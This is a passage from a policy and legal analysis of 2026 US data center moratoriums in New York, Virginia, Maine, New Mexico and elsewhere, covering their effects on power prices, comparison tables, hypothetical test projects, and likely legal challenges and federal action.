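The effect of a pause on bills depends heavily on where the rejected projects go. If a Virginia moratorium sent a data center to Ohio, it would still draw power from PJM, the regional grid that serves both states, and Virginians would face much the same capacity price. Dominion would not have to build lines for the data center, but would also lose its payments toward the grid. A move to Texas, which has a separate grid, would reduce demand on PJM. New York's grid covers only that state, so a pause there is more likely to limit local demand, though New York also trades power with its neighbors.

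Evidence on whether projects move is still limited. Tract found another Arizona site within three months, but that is one case. Miklian's comparison of construction starts in counties with and without restrictions was inconclusive and does not show whether a stalled developer gave up or built elsewhere.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began accepting a limited number again in 2022, under stricter efficiency standards. Developers built heavily just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The pause was probably not the only reason, since Johor also had cheaper land and power. Still, the case supports the industry's warning that projects will move when a good alternative is nearby. It also shows that a place with strong demand can reopen on stricter terms and still attract companies.

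A pause could give power supply time to catch up. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which tracks US counties from 2010 to 2024, finds that local power generation responds about three years after the first data center. A one-year halt like New York's is much shorter. Virginia's SB 843 would last long enough, but companies might postpone new power plants if they expected less demand. The shortage could then return when the pause ended.

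A pause may do harm where costs are already committed. PJM has already held its auctions for every year through May 2029, so most of the resulting charges would remain. The EPRI researchers warn that when expected demand does not arrive, utilities recover their fixed costs from fewer sales, which raises rates.

In future auctions, however, a credible halt could lower the price by lowering PJM's demand forecast, since nearly all of the data center charges in the December 2025 auction were for unbuilt sites. The effect would be largest if several PJM states acted together. One state acting alone might only change where PJM expects the demand.

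Moratoriums can also affect projects in places without one. According to Utility Dive, the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that growing opposition, including moratoriums, could weaken data center projects' credit by making approvals less certain. Lenders may then charge more or ask for firmer commitments. That could discourage speculative proposals, which would improve demand forecasts. It would also raise costs for developers who have customers and intend to build.

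AEP Ohio's experience suggests that the rules adopted during a pause can matter more than the delay. The pause gave the utility time to write a tariff for large loads, which regulators approved in 2025. Once developers had to commit money to stay in line, inquiries fell from 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000.

None of the price studies can measure how a statewide moratorium affects bills, because their data end in 2024 or 2025 and New York's pause began in July 2026. Researchers will eventually be able to compare New York with similar states, although its small data center market may make any effect hard to detect. A pause in Virginia would be a clearer test, but it would do much more harm if it turned out to be a mistake.

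## How the moratoriums compare and where they are open to legal challenge

The moratoriums differ most in which approvals they pause. New York's order would let a 30-megawatt data center proceed and might not stop a 60-megawatt one that needs only routine state permits, while Santa Fe County's moratorium would stop both. Developers have sued several local governments over pauses and bans, mostly arguing that officials violated their property rights or exceeded their legal powers. Congress has neither imposed a national moratorium nor overridden the state and local ones.

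### The measures side by side

The table includes Maine's vetoed bill because it is the only statewide pause that passed a legislature and would have stopped both state and local approvals. "None reported" means news accounts mention none.

| Measure | Legal form | Size limit | Length | What stops | Exempt projects | What ends it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
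| Monterey Park's Measure NDC | General plan amendment passed by voters | None reported | Permanent | Data centers anywhere in the city | None reported | Another public vote | In force |
| Maine's LD 307 | Statute | 20 MW | Until November 1, 2027 | State and local approvals | None | The date | Vetoed; override failed |
| New York's bill | Statute | 20 MW | One year | All approvals by the environmental department | Sites under construction; changes to existing permits; public research | The date | Passed; awaiting the governor |
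| New York's Executive Order 62 | Governor's order | 50 MW | About one year | Discretionary environmental permits | Applications complete by July 14, 2026; manufacturing, research, education and medical sites | A final impact study and findings | In force |
| Santa Fe County's moratorium | County measure | 1 MW | 18 months, to late December 2027 | County development permits | None reported | The date | In force |
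| New Mexico's planned bill | Statute | "Large-scale," not yet defined | Undecided | New data centers | Undecided | Undecided | Expected in January 2027 |
| Deb Haaland's planned order | Governor's order | "Large," not yet defined | Until new protections are in place | Probably state permits | Undecided | New rules | Promised for January 1, 2027 |
| Virginia's HB 1515 | Statute | 1 MW | Until July 1, 2028, at the latest | Local land use approvals | Projects with final local approval | Utilities meet pending requests, or the date | Postponed to the 2027 session |
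| Virginia's SB 843 | Statute | None reported | July 1, 2027, to July 1, 2030 | State and local approvals | None reported | The date | Filed for the 2027 session |

Virginia legislators may introduce more moratorium bills. In October, Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) reported that some legislators thought Governor Spanberger's plan did not go far enough.

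### Three test projects

Suppose a company proposes three data centers. One would draw 30 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 25,000 homes, and another would draw 60. The third would be a 99-megawatt campus with its own gas plant and no grid connection. The company has no approvals yet, and each project needs a local site plan and at least one discretionary state environmental permit. The table treats the pending and failed measures as if they were in force.

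| Measure | 30 MW, on the grid | 60 MW, on the grid | 99 MW, own gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Maine's LD 307 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| New York's bill | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if it uses any utility service |
| New York's order | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Santa Fe County | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| New Mexico's proposals | Depends on the size limit | Depends on the size limit | Probably stopped |
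| Virginia's HB 1515 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Virginia's SB 843 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Only New York's order clearly allows any of the three projects. If Governor Hochul signs the legislature's bill, the 30-megawatt project that the order allows will have to wait too.

The gas plant does not help the 99-megawatt campus avoid these measures, because it requires an air permit that the state can withhold. Virginia's SB 843 would also block the plant's own approvals.

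New York's bill might not cover such a campus if it bought gas directly from an interstate pipeline company and pumped its own water. The bill's definition of a data center, in the text published by the New York State Senate, includes only sites that receive or have requested electric, gas or water service from a utility or municipality, or have caused one to spend money on such service. A campus that used town water would therefore be covered.

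All three projects would have escaped the 100-megawatt bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data center grid connections until the state's grid operator and utility commission complete an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*. The halt can stop projects that need the grid but not a campus that stays off it, so it could produce the opposite result from New York's pause.

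### Projects that need no discretionary state permit

The 60-megawatt project might avoid New York's order without shrinking. The order pauses only discretionary permits, so developers who need only routine approvals still have "a clear path forward", according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm's examples of routine approvals are registrations and coverage under existing general permits for water discharges, which set standard conditions for many similar sites.

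A data center that uses grid power, town water and town sewers, and runs its backup generators only a few hours a year, might need nothing more from the environmental department. The gas-powered campus would almost certainly need a full air permit.

Kosek and Lee point out that the department can require applicants to state in writing whether a permit is for a data center. That prevents a developer from hiding a project's purpose, but it does not extend the order to routine approvals. The legislature's bill covers them because it bars the department from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval." This difference could matter as much as the two size limits.

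Maine's bill, Santa Fe County's moratorium and both Virginia bills block local approvals, at least one of which almost every data center needs. They do not depend on state environmental permits.

### Splitting a campus into smaller parts

A developer might also try to divide the 99-megawatt campus. New York's order counts all facilities on the same site or contiguous sites together, Davis Polk explains, while the bill counts facilities at the same site under common ownership or control. The results differ:

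| How the developer divides 99 megawatts | New York's order | New York's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Two 49.5 MW buildings on one site | Stopped | Stopped |
| Two 49.5 MW buildings a mile apart | Allowed | Stopped, since each exceeds 20 MW |
| Five 19.8 MW buildings on separate sites | Allowed | Allowed |
| Five 19.8 MW buildings on adjoining lots with unrelated owners | Probably stopped | Probably allowed |

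Maine's bill had no rule for adding buildings together, so it might not have covered a campus of five 19.8-megawatt buildings, even on one site. In Santa Fe County, the same campus would have to be split into at least 100 separate parts for each to fall below the limit.

Splitting a data center across several sites is expensive because each site needs its own land, substation and network links. Companies that train large AI models also want their chips close together, so splitting is more practical for data centers that store files or answer users' requests.

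An easier option is to make the project smaller, and Davis Polk advises developers to consider redesigning projects to fall below the order's 50-megawatt threshold. Cutting a 60-megawatt project to 49 megawatts would reduce its capacity by 18%, and the developer could not simply add the rest during the pause, because the order also covers expansions.

### Pauses that end on a date and pauses that end with rules

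If a moratorium has a fixed end date, developers know how long they have to wait, but the state may not have finished its rules by then. If the pause lasts until the rules are finished, developers cannot apply under the old rules, but officials can prolong the pause by working slowly.

Suppose a state expects to write its rules in 12 months and takes 20:

- A pause with a 12-month limit ends on time, and developers have eight months to seek approvals under the old rules.
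- A pause that lasts until the rules are finished runs for 20 months.
- A pause that ends when the rules are finished or after 18 months, whichever comes first, leaves a gap of two months.

The length of New York's pause depends on a final impact statement, which Kosek and Lee write is due within 12 months of the order. If the statement is late, the pause would last longer. A developer could ask a court to order the Department of Public Service to finish it, though judges are often reluctant to manage an agency's schedule.

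Virginia's HB 1515 takes the third approach, with July 1, 2028, as the latest end date. Minnesota's failed bill instead set an earliest end date, according to the Rockefeller Institute. It would have lasted until regulators submitted a report, and at least until July 2027. The institute also found that Wisconsin's bill would have barred existing data centers from operating until the bill's conditions were met. The owners of those centers would have had a much stronger legal case than developers waiting for a first permit.

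### The right to finish an approved project

A vested right protects a project from rules adopted after the project reaches a certain stage. In most states, a developer acquires this right only after getting a valid permit and doing substantial work or spending substantial money in reliance on it. A few states protect a developer from the day it files a complete application.

The real estate company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton, Ohio. In November 2026, about 80% of the city's voters approved a charter amendment that bans data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

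Prologis argues that the city approved its plans in 2025, gave it a zoning certificate that December and kept issuing permits. The company says it has spent more than $42 million. Residents' lawyers want the city to revoke the certificate.

The city has said it will defend the suit. It could argue that Prologis did some of the spending at its own risk, because a neighbor's appeal against the site plan was pending from late April until June. It could also argue that an approved building does not entitle Prologis to later phases. But Prologis has a strong claim to finish what the city has already permitted, and a vote by residents does not remove constitutional protection for property.

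Ohio may face the same dispute statewide. McGuireWoods reports a possible 2027 ballot initiative to ban data centers that need 25 megawatts or more.

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided having to defend a retroactive restriction. Although residents objected, its planning commission voted 5–0 on November 12 to approve a data center under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them in October.

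A developer with only a pending application usually has a weaker case. In August 2026, Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued Gibraltar, Michigan, over a moratorium that stopped their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They want to build a 100-megawatt data center at a former steel site (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). Michigan courts have traditionally required a permit and actual construction before a developer has a vested right to build, so the companies may do better by challenging how the city adopted the moratorium.

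Other developers have made broader constitutional claims, accusing cities and counties of denying them due process with moratoriums aimed at their projects, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. Some also claim that officials exceeded their authority or denied developers equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

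To win a due process claim, a developer normally has to identify a property interest that the government took away. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge to a moratorium partly because the developer had described its interest inconsistently, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can file again.

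A moratorium is also difficult to challenge on equal protection grounds. A city needs only a rational reason to treat data centers differently from warehouses, and data centers' demand for electricity is an obvious one.

SB 843 is the statewide measure most exposed to vested rights claims. Virginia law protects landowners who spend substantial sums in good faith reliance on a significant official act, such as a rezoning for a specific use. Legislators can change that law, but only within the limits of the state and federal constitutions. Exempting projects under construction, as New York's bill does, would eliminate the most sympathetic claims.

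### Compensation for a temporary halt

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the government must normally compensate a landowner when a regulation permanently removes all economic use of the land.

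In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that they were automatically owed compensation after a regional agency stopped nearly all building on their land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 6–3, reasoning that land keeps value during a pause because the owner can expect to use it later, and that automatic payments would push governments to plan in haste.

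Under the decision, a government may still owe compensation for a moratorium. Courts must weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The majority suggested that a halt of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," though it declined to set a limit. The dissenters argued that an owner denied all use for years suffers the same loss whether or not officials call the restriction temporary.

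Data center moratoriums are easier to defend than the Tahoe one in that they block only one use and leave the owner free to build a warehouse or keep farming. The financial loss from a short delay is also modest. If a developer borrows $40 million at 8% to buy land, a one-year pause costs $3.2 million in interest, and a three-year pause costs about $10 million, or a quarter of the land's price. By comparison, the Supreme Court in 1926 upheld a zoning law that reduced the value of some land by about 75%.

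A developer would have the strongest case if it bought land at a high price after the local government rezoned it for data centers, and a long moratorium then targeted its project. Santa Fe County faces little risk from such a claim because it had no proposals when it acted. SB 843's 36-month pause would be longer than the Tahoe one, and many companies in Virginia have bought land already zoned for data centers. Virginia would probably still win most of these cases if the land kept substantial value for other uses.

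### What a governor can order

Because a governor cannot make law, opponents of New York's order could argue that it unlawfully suspends deadlines the legislature set. The state's Uniform Procedures Act generally gives the environmental department 15 days to determine whether an application is complete, and 90 days to rule on a complete application that needs no hearing.

A developer could cite *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), in which New York's highest court struck down a governor's order that imposed broader financial disclosure rules on state employees than the legislature had adopted. The developer could also argue that legislators passed a bill to pause data center permits because they believed a pause required legislation.

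The state can reply that Hochul's order pauses only discretionary permits whose applications were incomplete. New York's environmental review law requires agencies to study a project's effects before approving it, so the state can defend the order as a way to carry out that review for many similar projects at once. This defense would weaken if the study ran far past its 12-month deadline or, as environmental groups fear, left out the effects that were supposed to justify the delay.

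Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro took a different approach in August 2026. His order sets conditions for data centers above 25 megawatts, including that they pay in full for the grid upgrades and power generation they need. According to McGuireWoods, if developers accept the conditions, the state reviews their projects while they seek local approvals. If they refuse, the state waits to start its review until they have all local approvals. In either case, the state issues no permits before local approval.

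The firm warns that the order may work as a moratorium where local governments are hostile. Shapiro can argue that he has only changed the sequence of state reviews. Developers can argue that the alternative is so slow that the conditions are effectively mandatory, and that only the legislature can impose mandatory conditions.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long held that this also limits what states can do. Courts usually strike down state laws that favor local businesses over those from other states. If a law treats both alike, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) requires a challenger to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

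Developers can point out that a data center in Virginia serves users across the country, so a three-year halt in the largest market would have effects far beyond the state. They could also cite *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), in which the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from reserving hydroelectric power for its own residents. That comparison is easier to make when officials defend a moratorium as a way to keep cheap electricity in the state.

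A data center moratorium restricts construction inside the state and applies to local and out-of-state developers alike, so the comparison with laws that block electricity sales across state lines is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A Commerce Clause challenge to such a moratorium would therefore probably fail.

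Some rules that follow a pause could be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the pause itself. Haaland's plan calls for New Mexico workers, and the Constitution limits a state's power to favor its own residents for private jobs. This would matter in practice at Santa Teresa, where many potential workers live just across the state line in El Paso. New Mexico would have more freedom to attach a hiring condition to money it gives a developer than to a permit.

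### State law and local bans

A local moratorium can fail because the state never gave the local government the power to adopt it. In May 2026, the county board in Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month pause. The local state's attorney declared it invalid, and without any court ruling, the county prepared to consider a $5 billion data center near the village of Latham as soon as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

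The threat of a lawsuit can also deter small governments that cannot afford a long case. Arauz Peña (2026) reported in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* that legal challenges from developers have made it hard for these counties to slow construction.

In New Jersey, a town may adopt a moratorium only in response to a clear and imminent danger to health, and for no more than six months, which may help explain why towns there have chosen bans instead. More than 25 had banned data centers by August 2026, according to *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026). Developers had sued two of them, Andover Township and Gloucester County's Monroe Township.

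Andover's officials first moved to rezone an industrial property for a data center, then banned data centers after residents protested. National Land Developers sued in July. Mayor Tom Walsh said that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness." The developer could use that remark to argue that the town was reacting to anger instead of planning for land use. The town can reply that officials may change their minds before approving a project, and that residents' objections to noise and water use are legitimate planning concerns.

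Some states also prevent a local government from excluding a lawful land use entirely. Saline Township, Michigan, faced a claim of exclusionary zoning in 2025 after refusing to rezone land for the 1,383-megawatt project there. The township settled within weeks, and the project went ahead. That case involved a zoning decision, not a moratorium, but a permanent ban in Michigan would be open to the same argument.

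Supporters of state control argue that data centers serve a whole region, and that if every town refuses them, the state loses an industry without deciding to. Opponents reply that neighbors bear the noise and pollution, so the government closest to them should decide. Legislatures can choose either side, as West Virginia and South Dakota have.

Monterey Park's city council cannot repeal Measure NDC, the city's data center ban, but California's legislature could override it, as it has overridden local zoning to allow more housing.

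### Federal action

Congress could also block state moratoriums or impose a national one, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which would halt new construction nationwide until the government completed environmental and economic studies. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442, in June.

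A national halt would keep developers from avoiding a moratorium by moving to another state, which no state can do alone. But *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July that the idea had little support. Neither bill has become law.

Legislators were more willing to act on electricity costs. The House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) in July. On September 16 the House passed what appears to be the same bill, which would direct states to consider federal standards for large electricity users, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) explains that the standards would have data centers absorb the cost of their electricity.

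Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked a Republican-led attempt to pass the House bill in the Senate. He said the bill did not go far enough and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. The House bill had not become law by early December. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

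The House bill would not override a state or local moratorium. It would require states to consider a standard but leave them free to reject it, and a rule on electricity costs would not entitle a developer to a permit. If Congress wanted to limit local bans, it could copy the approach of its 1996 telecommunications law, which lets local governments regulate where cell towers go but bars them from prohibiting wireless service altogether.

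President Trump has supported data center construction but has not tried to remove most local control over it. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. Local zoning has less force on federal land, though a private developer there may still need state environmental permits.

Trump's December 2025 executive order asked for federal legislation to override many state AI laws. But it told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. Under that exception, officials could still propose a federal law that speeds up permits for all kinds of construction, which could shorten a state moratorium without mentioning data centers.

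Federal law may limit how long a state can halt air permits. The Clean Air Act requires regulators to decide within one year on a complete application to build certain large sources of pollution, which could include the gas plant at the 99-megawatt campus. New York's order reduces the conflict with this deadline by holding only incomplete applications. Under SB 843, Virginia could meet the deadline by denying the permit, and the developer would then have to reapply after the moratorium ended in 2030.
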